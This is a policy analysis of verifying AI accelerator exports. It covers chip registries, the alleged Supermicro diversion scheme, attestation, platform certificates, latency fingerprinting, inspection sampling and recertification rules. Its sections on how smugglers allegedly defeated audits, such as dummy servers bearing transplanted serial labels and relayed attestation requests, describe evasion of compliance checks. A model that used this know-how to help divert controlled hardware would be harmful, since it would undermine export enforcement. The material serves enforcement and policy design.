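Johari did not say whether operators would have to disclose models and serial numbers, or whether officials would visit. If the law requires only totals, an operator could send 500 H200s to China, replace them with 500 cheaper controlled chips, and report the same number as before.

### One server, three kinds of registry

Suppose an American manufacturer sells a server with eight H200s to a licensed data centre in Johor, Malaysia. Two years later the data centre sells it to a dealer in Singapore. The dealer removes the eight accelerator modules, sells four to a Thai university and four to a trading company in Hong Kong, and sells the rest of the machine for parts. The trading company sends its four to Shenzhen. The dealer had a US licence for the Thai sale but did not disclose the Hong Kong sale.

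| Event | List of product types | List of companies | Record of individual chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale to Johor | Server model approved | Data centre approved | Eight serial numbers in Johor |
| Resale to Singapore | No change | Dealer on no list, approved or barred | Eight serial numbers at the dealer's address, if somebody reports the sale |
| Dealer splits the server | Model still approved, though this machine is gone | No change | No change, unless the record links chips to servers |
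| Four chips to Thailand | No change | University on no list | Four serial numbers move to the university |
| Four chips to Hong Kong | No change | Trading company, founded last month, on no list | Four serial numbers still in Singapore |
| Police find one in Shenzhen | H200 is a controlled type | BIS may now bar the trading company | The serial number leads to the dealer |

The product list was accurate throughout but didn't help. The company list improved only after the chips were gone. The chip record was wrong about four of the eight chips because the smuggler filed no reports, but investigators got a name from its last accurate entry. An inspector could also have used the record to expose the dealer earlier by asking to see those four chips.

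Most of the actual proposals would have missed this case. One server is far below the CNAS reporting threshold, and the Future of Life Institute's registry would stop at the US border. Malaysia would have recorded eight imports, but the plan as announced does not mention reporting sales. Only a scheme that covered every transfer in every country would have filled in the right-hand column, and Convergence Analysis thought allies would resist that kind of scheme.

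### Objections and replies

Data-centre operators do not want to tell competitors or foreign governments how many accelerators they have. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told a local newspaper that most operators in Malaysia have signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. Operators that only rent out space and power may not know who uses the machines. Tan proposes a secure, confidential channel to the authorities, which is how US export filings already work. Confidentiality does not help a company that distrusts the government receiving the data. A French cloud provider might accept a French registry whose officials answer specific questions from Washington, but this arrangement would be slower and would depend on those officials caring about diversion.

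BIS's lack of staff is a more practical problem. If licence applications wait for months, large numbers of transfer notices may pile up unread. Supporters reply that computers can do most of the matching, and software can catch inconsistencies within the data, such as a serial number that two companies report at once. But an inspector still has to travel to check a doubtful address in Malaysia, and a registry would raise more such doubts than BIS can now follow up. It would at least help the agency choose its few inspections better.

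A central registry of valuable hardware and its addresses would also attract thieves and foreign intelligence services. A server with eight H200s costs a few hundred thousand dollars and fits in a van. The risk is smaller for chips in large data centres, which have guards and whose locations are seldom secret, than for chips in warehouses or on lorries. Registry operators could reduce the risk by storing only a country and a site code, keeping street addresses in a separate system, and delaying entries for goods in transit. Registration also makes stolen chips harder to sell to buyers who check serial numbers, such as universities, but it hardly deters thieves who sell to smugglers.

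The burden on honest resellers is the hardest objection to answer, because the firms most affected have done nothing wrong. A large distributor can connect its stock system to a government website, but a dealer in used servers with six employees would have to open each machine, record eight serial numbers, identify the buyer and worry that a typing error could lead to an investigation. US rules already require exporters to keep records for five years, so some of the information exists. A threshold of 100 items would exempt the small dealer completely, but it would leave open the gap that the Johor server went through. As a compromise, the maker could register every chip at the factory, and a short notice could be required only when a chip crosses a border, not when it is resold domestically. The dealer in Singapore would then have had to file two notices, and Thai customs could have confirmed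 one of them.

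## Certified hardware and installed hardware

A certificate or a registry entry describes hardware as it was on the day somebody tested it or wrote the entry. The hardware in the rack months later can differ from that description for any of four reasons.

A certified unit may be missing from its recorded location because its owner sold it or smuggled it abroad, leaving an empty shelf, a replica or a cheaper chip in its place. In other cases the unit is where it should be, but somebody has replaced a part, most often during an ordinary repair. A unit may also never have matched its certified type, because the factory fitted something different or the seller lied. Sometimes only the record is wrong, for example when an operator moves eight servers to another building and nobody files the notice.

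If a serial number isn't at its recorded location, an inspector can't tell at first whether the hardware was smuggled or a clerk was slow to update the record, and has to spend time finding out.

False descriptions can also understate the hardware. A dishonest seller might pass off an older accelerator as an H200, but an exporter trying to avoid a licence would rather make an H200 look weaker. Alan Hao Hsu, who ran a company near Houston, pleaded guilty in a case involving $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. In KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025), a prosecutor describes shipping papers that listed "adapter modules, adapter cards and computer servers". The chips were genuine, and a customs officer who opened a box would have needed to recognize an H200 on sight to notice the false description.

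### The Supermicro case

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to send AI servers to China without licences. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* sets out the prosecutors' claims, which are allegations unless a defendant admits them or a court upholds them. The prosecutors did not name the server maker, but Supermicro confirmed the same day, in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), that all three had links to the company and that it was not a defendant. The three are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder who sat on the board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker.

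Prosecutors allege that the three used a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1," as a false customer. It bought about $2.5 billion of servers from Supermicro in 2024 and 2025. A logistics firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, including about $510 million worth in a few weeks of April and May 2025. At roughly $300,000 per eight-accelerator server, $510 million would buy about 1,700 servers and $2.5 billion would buy more than 8,000.

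As Company-1's orders grew, Supermicro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits. According to a summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the group allegedly got past these checks. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to have the holds lifted, Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and the group produced false leases so that Company-1 appeared to have enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

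According to prosecutors, the group filled a rented warehouse with thousands of non-working copies of the servers for an audit in August 2025, when the real servers were already in China. The group reused some of the copies in December, when the Commerce Department wanted to inspect Company-1's purchases. Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers, then put them on the copies and their boxes. Surveillance cameras filmed them. The prosecutors called this an attempt to pass the inspection but did not say whether it worked.

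Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The court moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027, as Gerut (2026) reported in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*. Chang was still at large when prosecutors announced the charges. Sun's plea is strong evidence of a conspiracy, but it doesn't establish what Liaw knew or did. Supermicro's independent directors found no evidence that current senior managers knew of a conspiracy.

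The case has since spread. Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry said in November 2026 that it was investigating possible false declarations in server purchases. According to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer*, the ministry complained of limited cooperation from Supermicro, which disputes this. Nvidia has reportedly tightened its own checks on AI servers (Chen 2026, *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further*).

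### Graphics cards with extra memory

In the Supermicro case, the servers were allegedly gone. A unit's contents can also change while it stays with its owner and keeps its model name. The clearest examples are gaming graphics cards, whose memory chips sit on the circuit board beside the processor. An H200's memory is far harder to change because it is inside the same package as the logic die.

Large AI models need a lot of memory, so there is a market for cards with more than Nvidia installed. A workshop in Michigan will double the memory of an RTX 4090 from 24 to 48 gigabytes for $1,700, according to a Russian news report, *Владельцам RTX 4090 предлагают увеличить память с 24 до 48 ГБ* (2026). The card keeps its bandwidth of about 900 gigabytes per second and power draw of 450 watts. The workshop runs each card for 48 hours before shipping it and gives a 90-day warranty. It also fits a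 new cooler that makes the card look from the outside like one of Nvidia's professional models.

Most of this trade seems to be in China. Hardwareluxx's *Modding der GeForce RTX 4080*, a German report, describes RTX 4080 cards selling there with 32 gigabytes of memory instead of 16, for about $1,480. These cards match no official configuration from Nvidia or its partners and usually carry no manufacturer's warranty. Buyers could not use a certificate for the RTX 4080 model to learn about the memory in these cards.

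Adding memory doesn't change a card's total processing performance (TPP), because the processor is the same. An RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,300 with either amount of memory, which is above the 4,800 threshold. The RTX 5080 has a TPP of about 3,600 and stays outside the export control entry because Nvidia designs and markets it for games, not data centres. In *Modders are upgrading Nvidia RTX 5080 cards to 32GB of VRAM*, Maruccia relays a Chinese repair technician's claim from December 2025 that workshops were already doubling the card's memory. They favour cards whose cooling lets several fit in one server for AI work. The exclusion depends on Nvidia's description of the product, which was accurate when the card left the factory, and not on later modifications.

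Some advertised cards may not exist. A Shenzhen company offered an RTX 5090 with 96 gigabytes of memory, three times the official amount, for $3,888. Tom's Hardware's *China-modified Nvidia RTX 5090 with massive 96GB of memory appears on Alibaba* found such a card technically plausible but the listing doubtful. The seller listed a type of memory whose chips are too small to total 96 gigabytes, and a speed well below that type's normal speed. Anyone who knew the parts could spot the problem from the datasheet alone, which is unusual for a false declaration.

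### Labels, lids and power switches

A label that matches the record shows only that the box carries a sticker with the right number, which is very weak evidence of what is inside once the owner has had time to prepare. Label checks still find honest errors and careless smugglers, and each takes less than a minute, so an inspector would start with them anyway.

Lifting a server's lid shows whether it contains eight accelerator modules. It is also the only quick check that can sometimes reveal who made a small part, because many chipmakers print a name or logo on the casing. It rarely identifies SMIC as the manufacturer, because SMIC's chips usually carry other companies' brands.

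Switching the server on would have exposed a non-working copy immediately. A running server reports the model, serial number and memory size of each accelerator, and the inspector can time a standard calculation to check that the speed matches the reported model. The owner controls the software that produces those reports and could alter them, so a careful inspector would start the server from their own disk. The timing is harder to fake because a slow chip can't complete the calculation as quickly as a fast one.

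A server with eight H200s can draw about 10 kilowatts, and a warehouse full of boxed servers lacks the power and cooling to run many of them. The inspector might have to pick a few at random and have them escorted to a data centre to be tested. Companies do sometimes store servers for months while they wait for a building, but a customer with a thousand unplugged machines should still expect a few to be taken for testing.

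### Cryptographic attestation by Nvidia accelerators

The device signs a cryptographic attestation, so an inspector needn't rely on stickers. The device signs with a private key that stays secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. A certificate, in this technical sense, is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular device.

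Nvidia publishes only an outline of its system. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the details at IBM Research and Ohio State University by intercepting the traffic between an H100 and its driver, the software through which a computer controls the chip. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a private key into fuses on each chip. The key is different for every chip and nobody can rewrite it. The process then runs like this:

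1. When the chip starts, it first runs code that Nvidia fixed permanently in the silicon. That code checks and loads the next layer of firmware. The chip then mixes its fused secret with measurements of the firmware to make a second key, the attestation key. A measurement here is a short digital fingerprint that changes if any of the software changes.
2. The verifier, a program acting for whoever wants the proof, picks a fresh random number and sends it with its request. Because the signed reply has to match that number, nobody can pass off a report recorded last year. A user's question on Nvidia's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, lists this as the opening step.
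3. The verifier collects five certificates, two from the chip and three from the driver. The chip's identity key vouches for the attestation key, an Nvidia authority vouches for the identity key, and so on up to a root certificate that Nvidia signs itself. The verifier uses its own copy of the root, in case somebody has tampered with the driver.
4. It asks Nvidia's online service whether the company has revoked any of these certificates. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* describes the service as giving real-time answers.
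5. The chip sends its report, signed with the attestation key. The report holds 64 records of measured firmware and settings, along with the version numbers of the driver and firmware.
6. The verifier downloads Nvidia's signed reference values for those versions and compares them with the report. If any measurement differs, the chip is not in the expected state.

An owner can run these checks itself or send the evidence to Nvidia. According to Nvidia's *Architecture Overview*, a central cloud service will do the final verification and return a signed result. A government might find this convenient, but Nvidia would then sell the chip, keep the reference values and judge the result.

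Passing an attestation check is strong evidence that a genuine Nvidia chip with approved firmware produced the reply. A dummy server would fail because it has no key fused into a chip. Each chip has a unique identity certificate, so a registry could record the certificates at the factory. An inspector could then match chips to registry entries without reading a sticker.

A failed attestation is harder to interpret. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* explains that a revoked status may just mean that the owner needs a newer driver or firmware version. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists "expired" as a possible certificate state, separate from "revoked" and "invalid". A data centre that puts off its updates could therefore fail for reasons unrelated to smuggling.

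Attestation doesn't show where the chip is. A box in Malaysia could pass the verifier's request over the internet to a real H200 in Shenzhen and return that chip's valid signature. The random number in the request doesn't prevent this, because the reply is fresh. An on-site inspector can disconnect the box from the network before the test. A remote verifier can time the reply, which is the idea behind location verification.

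Physical attacks are another gap. Gu and colleagues leave out an attacker who opens the package to probe the wiring inside, which they consider difficult and likely to ruin the chip. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) observe that makers of commercial accelerators exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against. Their *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for protecting the most valuable AI systems from hostile governments, calls for counterfeit detection, physical inspection and tamper detection of components as well as attestation.

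Attestation establishes that the accelerator is Nvidia's, but it doesn't identify any other manufacturer, including the foundry and the supplier of the memory stacks. Nvidia could presumably look these up in its production records once it knew which chip had produced the attestation report. The measurements cover the accelerator's own firmware and settings, so replacing a power controller elsewhere in the server would leave them unchanged.

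Outsiders also have trouble judging the system itself, because most of the code is closed. Gu and colleagues could not determine which of two security processors inside the chip carries out the attestation. They tested one H100 at a time because their set-up did not support several at once.

### Signed certificates for whole servers

A platform certificate covers the rest of the machine. The server maker signs a list of the components in one particular server and ties it to a security chip on the main board with its own key. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes security standards, published the current version of the format, 2.1, in January 2026. The group's *TCG Platform Certificate Profile* (2026) allows each component's entry to include its manufacturer, model and serial number, and presents the list as an answer to calls for a hardware bill of materials.

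When the server arrives, the buyer's software checks the maker's signature, confirms that the security chip is the right one, and compares the components the machine reports with the list. The US National Security Agency maintains software for working with these certificates, and its *v2.1 Overview* confirms that 2.1 is the latest version. The group's 2024 slides, *Supply Chain Assurance Using TCG Technology*, show that the redesign that began with version 2.0 was also meant to bind the parts list to the firmware, so that a verifier could check both together.

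After a server leaves the factory, a company that adds memory or swaps a network card can also issue a "delta" certificate recording the change. The Trusted Computing Group intends these for system integrators and resellers, among others. If a dealer removed eight accelerators from a server in Singapore and issued no delta certificate, the server's certificate would still list them, whether the dealer was hiding the removal or had forgotten the paperwork.

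Of these checks, only the platform certificate has a field for who made each part. The entry is a declaration by the server maker, and the signature shows only that the server maker wrote it and that nobody has altered it since. For a power chip, the manufacturer field would normally name the brand. The format can also record the foundry, but the server maker would have to get that information from its suppliers, as with any hardware bill of materials.

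The comparison also works only for parts that can identify themselves to software, such as accelerators, drives and memory modules, so it misses many of the small chips on a power board. A counterfeit drive with a copied serial number would pass.

### Recognizing a chip by its memory delays

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, June 2026) describes a program that identifies a GPU (graphics processing unit, the kind of processor Nvidia sells as an accelerator) from how long it takes to fetch data from memory. The program is meant for customers who rent accelerators over the internet and cannot see the machine. Any customer can run it, without Nvidia's keys or the server maker's signature.

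An accelerator contains many computing units spread across the silicon. A unit close to a particular part of the memory gets data from it slightly sooner than a distant unit does. The program makes the units take turns, so that they don't slow each other down, and has each one read from 64 places spread across the memory. It bypasses the chip's fast temporary storage, which would hide the differences. It records the delays, in clock cycles, in a table with a row for each unit and a column for each place.

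Three generations of Nvidia accelerator gave different patterns:

| Chip | Computing units | Pattern in the delays | Extra delay for crossing between halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 80 | No division | None |
| H200 | 132 | Two groups of 66 | 31 cycles |
| B200 | 148 | Two groups of 74 | 30 cycles |

Nvidia's newer B200 accelerator has two logic dies in one package. A unit reads memory on its own side in about 278 cycles and memory on the other side in about 308, a difference of 15.5 nanoseconds. To test whether such small gaps were reliable, Alpay and Alpay ran an RTX 5090 graphics card at full load for six hours and repeated the measurement every minute. A unit's delay typically varied by 0.09 cycles, so a 30-cycle gap is far too large to be noise.

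The evidence comes from five rented chips, each a different model. For export control, the difficult comparison is between models that share a design, such as the H100, H200 and H20, but Alpay and Alpay did not test an H100 or an H20. The delay pattern might not distinguish an H100 from an H200, though the amount of memory would. The count of working units should identify an H20 if Nvidia disabled some of them, but this would need to be tested.

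They also propose using the table of delays as a fingerprint for an individual chip. Their test told an RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000 with 100 percent accuracy, after adjustments to keep the program from relying on average speed. However, these are different products, with 170 and 188 units. A registry would need to tell one H200 from another, and they rely on earlier research into timing differences between chips of the same model for that.

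The same program gathers evidence of location by timing signals between the rented machine and computers at known places. For a B200, timings from 168 measuring points around the world placed the machine within 44 kilometres of the data centre the provider named, and ruled out all 11 false locations that Alpay and Alpay tried. A cruder version with 30 measuring points ruled out nine of 11 false locations, but could not exclude Reykjavik for a machine in Sofia. An owner can delay a signal but cannot speed it up, so a quick reply is good evidence that a chip is nearby, whereas a slow reply does not establish where it is. Combining the timing with the fingerprint would also make it harder to relay a request to a chip elsewhere, provided the fingerprint is unique.

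The method doesn't show whether the firmware is genuine or who made any of the parts, and the owner can refuse to run the program. The program's output files carry digital fingerprints, so a third party can confirm that nobody has altered the numbers, but not that they came from the chip in question, so an inspector would want to run the program personally.

### Which check catches which problem

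| Problem | Labels | Switching on | Nvidia attestation | Platform certificate | Memory delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-working copy with genuine labels | Missed | Caught | Caught, if the request cannot be relayed | Caught | Caught |
| H100s in a server sold as having H200s, with false labels | Missed | Caught, by memory size | Caught, by firmware version | Caught, if the certificate lists the accelerators | Untested |
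| Genuine server in the wrong country, checked remotely | No visit | No visit | Missed | Missed | Caught only by the network timing |
| Power chip from a different maker | Missed | Missed, though a look inside may help | Missed | Missed, unless the chip can identify itself | Missed |
| Graphics card with extra memory | Missed | Caught | Not available on such cards | Caught, if the certificate lists the memory | Untested |

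The fourth row, a swapped power chip, is the worst case for a rule about origin. None of the electronic checks reliably detects the swap, so an agency that cares about such parts still depends on suppliers' declarations or on a laboratory that takes the chip apart.

### How many units to check

Nobody will test every server in a large data centre, so inspectors take samples. Let f be the share of units that are fake, d the probability that the check catches a fake when it meets one, and n the number of units checked. A single random check finds a fake with probability f × d, because the inspector has to pick one and then notice it. It therefore finds nothing with probability 1 − fd. If the checks are independent, all n of them find nothing with probability (1 − fd)^n, so the chance of finding at least one fake is

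**1 − (1 − fd)^n**

Suppose 5 percent of the units are fake (f = 0.05) and the check detects every fake it examines (d = 1). Checking 59 randomly chosen units then gives a 1 − 0.95^59, or about 95 percent, chance of finding at least one fake. The total number of units in the building hardly matters if it is large. If it is small, the inspector needs somewhat fewer checks, because no unit is checked twice.

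The table gives the number of checks needed for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one fake.

| Share of fakes | d = 1 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.1 | d = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 299 | 598 | 2,995 | No number is enough |
| 5 percent | 59 | 119 | 598 | No number is enough |
| 50 percent | 5 | 11 | 59 | No number is enough |
| 100 percent | 1 | 5 | 29 | No number is enough |

If the allegations in the Supermicro case are right, Company-1's warehouse belonged near the bottom of the table, since most of what the auditors came to see was fake. Switching on one or two servers chosen at random would very probably have exposed the fakes. Reading labels belongs in the last column, because every copy carried a convincing one. Reading even 3,000 of them would not have revealed the fakes.

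The formula assumes that the checks are independent, which is often too optimistic. Fakes from the same maker are usually made the same way, so a check that misses the first will probably miss the rest. If an inspector thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a smuggler has found a trick that always beats the test, repeating the test can't raise the chance of discovery above 50 percent. A few checks of a different kind would help more than hundreds of the same kind.

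A small sample can miss diversions even when the check would catch any diversion in the sample. An earlier internal review, which Supermicro's board commissioned in 2024, covered 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to get around the controls. Gerut points out that, by the dates in the court records, the alleged smuggling was going on at the time. If 5 percent of the company's export transactions had been diversions and the paperwork had revealed every one, a random sample of 11 would still have had only a 43 percent chance of including any.

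The inspector also has to choose the units, and choose them at random. If the owner picks which servers to show, they can all be genuine even when many others in the building are fake. The owner can also influence the sample less obviously, by saying that a selected server is away for repair, if the inspector then accepts a substitute. It is safer to count a missing server as a failure until someone produces it.

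Checks can also fail genuine hardware, for example when a data centre is running an old driver. If a test wrongly fails 1 percent of genuine units, an inspector who tests 59 genuine units has a 45 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Before accusing anyone, the inspector would have to update the software on the failed unit and test it again, or open it up.

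## Changes after certification and the cost of recertifying

A genuine server can stop matching its certificate for innocent reasons, such as a repair, a new supplier or a firmware update. A certification scheme has to specify which of these changes require recertification, without making makers seek new approval for trivial changes or letting certificates fall out of step with the machines being sold.

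### A test for significant changes

A certificate contains statements about a product, backed by evidence. A change to the product is significant if it could make one of those statements false or if it leaves one without evidence. A firmware update often leaves statements without evidence because the laboratory tested the old version, even though the chip's security functions may work as well as before.

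The same change can therefore matter for one certificate and be irrelevant to another:

| Change | Performance | Origin | Security functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New revision of the logic die | Usually none | None if the same foundry makes it | Yes, if it alters the start-up code or key storage |
| Second memory supplier | None if speed and capacity are the same | Yes | Usually none |
| Firmware update | Only if it raises the chip's top speed | None for the hardware | Yes |
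| New power or cooling system | Usually none | Yes, since it brings new power chips | Only if it has a controller that can reach the accelerator |
| Repaired board | None if the new part is the same type | Yes, if the spare comes from another maker | Yes, if the repair replaces a chip that holds keys |

A performance certificate stays valid after most changes, because TPP follows from the design. Better cooling lets an accelerator hold its top speed for longer and do more work in a day, but its TPP stays the same unless the maker also raises the top speed. A tiny increase can push a chip over a nearby threshold. Firmware that raised the H20's peak speed by 1.4 percent would take its TPP past 2,400 and into paragraph .b of the export control entry. A rule that exempted all changes under, say, 5 percent would be too loose for the H20 and needlessly strict for the H200, which is far below the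 ceiling for case-by-case licences. It makes more sense to require recertification when a figure rises above its certified value.

The size of a hardware change doesn't matter when certifying origin. A server can become ineligible for federal purchase if its maker adds CXMT as a second memory supplier, even if the modules perform identically. If the certificate names every permitted supplier, the maker can switch among them freely and needs a review only when it adds a new one.

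The effect of a change is hardest to judge for security functions, because the size of the change is a poor guide. One wrong line in the code that checks firmware signatures can disable the check, while replacing the whole cooling system might not affect it. Someone has to read the design to know, and usually only the maker or a laboratory with the maker's files can do that.

### The FCC's permitted changes

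The FCC has dealt with this problem for decades in its approvals of radio equipment. Its certification covers the sample that a laboratory tested and all later units identical to it, apart from permitted changes, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2015). The starting point is strict. A maker must apply again whenever it changes a product's "design, circuitry or construction", in the words of the rule that FindLaw reproduces. The three classes of permitted change are exceptions to it, and eCFR's *Changes in certificated equipment*, the government's online text of the rule, sets them out:

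| Class | What changes | What the maker must do |
|---|---|---|
| I | No characteristic that the maker reported to the FCC gets worse | Nothing |
| II | A reported characteristic gets worse but still meets the FCC's limits | Submit test results and signed certifications, then wait for acknowledgement before selling the changed product |
| III | New software takes a software-defined radio outside its approved frequencies, signal type or power | Submit test results and signed certifications, then wait before loading the software |

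Some hardware changes fall outside all three classes. A maker that alters the circuits setting a radio's frequency, or raises its maximum power, generally needs a new certification. But anyone may change software that doesn't affect the radio emissions, without telling the FCC.

The software class dates from 2001. Until then, a maker that changed a transmitter's frequencies, power or type of emission had to obtain a new approval before selling the changed version. By 2001, engineers could make such changes in software alone, as the Federal Register's *Software Defined Radios* (2001) explained.

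An export rule for accelerators could borrow the FCC's classes of changes, but it would have to reverse the test for performance. The FCC checks whether a change makes a radio worse, for instance by increasing the interference it emits, whereas an export rule would need to check whether a change makes an accelerator perform better. For security functions, the rule should check for degradation, as the FCC does. A change of origin is neither an improvement nor a degradation, so the rule would only need to check the name of the new source.

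The FCC does check origin. Each Class II or III filing must contain a signed certification that the equipment isn't barred and a statement on whether the applicant is on the Covered List. A maker of barred equipment cannot use the permitted classes. An ordinary technical change therefore prompts a new check on the maker, even years after the original approval.

The weak point is Class I, where the maker alone decides that a change has made nothing worse and files nothing. The FCC can discover a wrong decision only by testing a unit on sale or hearing from someone who has tested one. The rule is stricter about combined changes. A maker cannot use the software class on a product that has already had a Class II change, presumably because nobody would have tested the new software on the altered hardware.

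The private certification bodies that handle these filings set their own prices, and the rule on permitted changes gives no deadline for an acknowledgement.

### Revalidation under FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3 is the US standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and protects the keys. AI servers already contain such modules, for example in encrypted drives and management computers, and federal agencies must buy validated ones. An accredited laboratory tests the module. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security then review the laboratory's report and issue a certificate, which normally lasts five years.

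NIST's *FIPS 140-3 CMVP Management Manual*, in its May 2025 edition, lists twelve kinds of submission, and NIST publishes the fee for each. These seven show the range:

| Submission | When it applies | NIST fee, 2026 | Testing | Certificate's expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor update | New contact details or corrected wording | $0 | None | Unchanged |
| Non-security change | The change affects nothing that the standard covers | $2,500 | Affected requirements | Unchanged |
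| Vulnerability fix | The change repairs a published security flaw and does nothing else | $2,500 | Affected requirements and a short set of repeat tests | Unchanged |
| New enclosure | Only the protective casing changes | $2,500 | Physical security | Unchanged |
| Move to another chip | A validated security block goes unchanged into a new chip | $2,500 | Full set of repeat tests | Carried over |
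| Update | Less than 30 percent of the security content changes | $5,500 | Affected requirements and the full set of repeat tests | Five more years |
| Full submission | The module is new, or the change is larger | $16,000 to $19,000 | Everything | Five years |

NIST can add up to $4,000 if a submission takes extra time to review.

The 30 percent limit is the closest either system comes to a numerical test for a significant change. The laboratory separately counts changes to the module's cryptographic functions, its keys and other sensitive values, the security services it offers, its self-tests and its security states, and none of the five may change by more than 30 percent. If a module offers ten security services and the maker changes two, the change is 20 percent and passes. A module could change by 29 percent on every count and still qualify as an update. A trivial change to one service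 also counts the same as a complete rewrite. NIST reviewers can overrule the laboratory and demand a full submission, so for them the limit is as much a guide as a rule.

A certificate covers the exact version that the laboratory tested. If the maker patches a security flaw in the module, the flawed version keeps its validation and the patched version starts with none, according to NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016). NIST strongly recommends patching anyway and submitting the new version through the fast route for vulnerability fixes. When that review ends, NIST normally removes the flawed version from the certificate.

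*Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)*, from NIST's own cybersecurity centre, describes a dilemma for federal users, who need frequent patches to stay ahead of attackers but cannot install them quickly and keep their validated status. Accelerator firmware would raise the same dilemma. If an export licence depended on certified location verification, a data centre that installed an urgent patch could be in breach until the laboratory had tested the new version. If it waited, it would be running firmware that a smuggler might know how to defeat.

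### Waiting times and the pace of new chips

The NIST fees are a small burden compared with the wait. Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026), in *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, report that testing and validation have recently taken up to two years, while software makers release new versions within weeks or months. They attribute the delays to limited staff, incomplete submissions and unclear documents.

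Two modules spent most of their time in NIST's process waiting. According to *FIPS 140 MIP entry* on sec-certs, a website that tracks security certificates, a security engine for Amazon's data-centre hardware had spent at least 377 days in the process by June 2026. It waited for a reviewer for 329 of those days, and the review itself, including questions to the laboratory and the answers, took 48. An Intel module took at least 341 days, including 250 days of waiting, according to sec-certs.

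The queue has since shrunk. Lawlor (2025), of the test laboratory Lightship Security, counted 236 modules in process in September 2025 and estimated that about 15 people worked on the programme. The programme had issued seven validations in August and September, and at that pace the 236 modules would have taken more than five years. Lawlor also reported a plan to clear the queue by mid-2026, partly through narrower reviews of some modules. The plan seems largely to have worked. NIST's *Modules In Process List* for 23 November 2026 contains 183 modules and names 174 of them. Only 12 of the named modules were waiting for a reviewer. Eight of those had joined the queue within the previous four weeks, and the other four were SK hynix drives that had waited for most of a year or longer. NIST was waiting for the test laboratories to answer its comments on about 50 others.

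Even without a long queue, a review takes months. The security software company SafeLogic submitted a module for review on 19 May 2026. Archer (2026), in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*, expected approval before the end of the year. In late November the module was still in the comment stage.

Before all this, a module goes through laboratory testing, and NIST's *IUT List* covers the modules still at that stage. Hewlett Packard Enterprise's iLO 7, the management computer in the company's servers, joined the list in June 2025 and was still on it on 28 November 2026. Its successor, iLO 8, had joined in October, before iLO 7 had left the laboratory. The laboratories supply the entries and NIST knows little about their progress, so iLO 7 may have been waiting for the company to act.

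Accelerators change at least as quickly. Nvidia said in 2024 that it would release a new generation of data-centre accelerators every year. If certifying the security functions of each generation took 18 months, the certificate would arrive about six months after the next generation went on sale. China's evaluators, who aim to assess an AI chip in about four months, could keep up if they met their target. Performance tests like those for H200 exports should be quicker still.

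### What the rules cost chip and server makers

Nobody appears to have published the cost of recertifying an AI accelerator or server after a change, and the nearest figures are for other products and other duties. For the proposed ban on certain Chinese chips, the government estimated that redesigning a product would cost $325,000 on average, but it did not separate AI servers from other products. BIS's estimate for foundries covers only their paperwork about designers. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs*, on makers of the specialized machines that store cryptographic keys, estimates that FIPS 140-3 certification can easily cost $200,000 or more over 18 to 30 months. NIST's fee would be less than a tenth of that. The rest goes to the laboratory and consultants, whose questions the maker's own engineers also have to answer.

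NIST's charges have also risen. The fee for a full submission at the lowest security level was $8,000 in October 2019 and has been $16,000 since January 2025. In 2020 NIST planned no basic fee for reviewing a vulnerability fix under FIPS 140-3, but it now charges $2,500. That fee is trivial for Intel but a small deterrent to a company whose cheap product needs patching several times a year.

### Example: 60 servers or 12 parts

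If each configuration needs its own certificate, the number of certificates can grow much faster than the number of parts. Suppose a server maker offers four accelerator boards, ordinary memory modules from three suppliers, and five power and cooling options. If customers can combine them freely, the maker sells 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 configurations made from only 4 + 3 + 5 = 12 parts.

At $20,000 per review, certifying every configuration would cost $1.2 million, and certifying every part would cost $240,000. Each change widens the gap. For example, a fourth memory supplier would create 20 new configurations, which would cost another $400,000 to certify, but only one new part, which would cost $20,000.

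Certifying parts works well for origin. If none of the 12 parts contains a chip from a listed company, neither does the finished server, as long as those parts include everything in it, down to the cables. It also works for TPP, because a server's TPP is the sum of its accelerators' TPP. The maker would still have to show that it built each server only from certified parts, which it could do with a signed list of components.

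Testing parts separately works less well for security functions, since two parts can each pass alone and be unsafe together. For example, an accelerator may accept firmware only from its own server's management computer, but a power board may come with software that lets an outsider control that computer. A laboratory could test combinations of parts without testing all 60. Each server has one accelerator board, memory from one supplier and one power option, so 20 well-chosen servers are enough to include every pair of parts. These tests would miss only faults that need a particular combination of all three.

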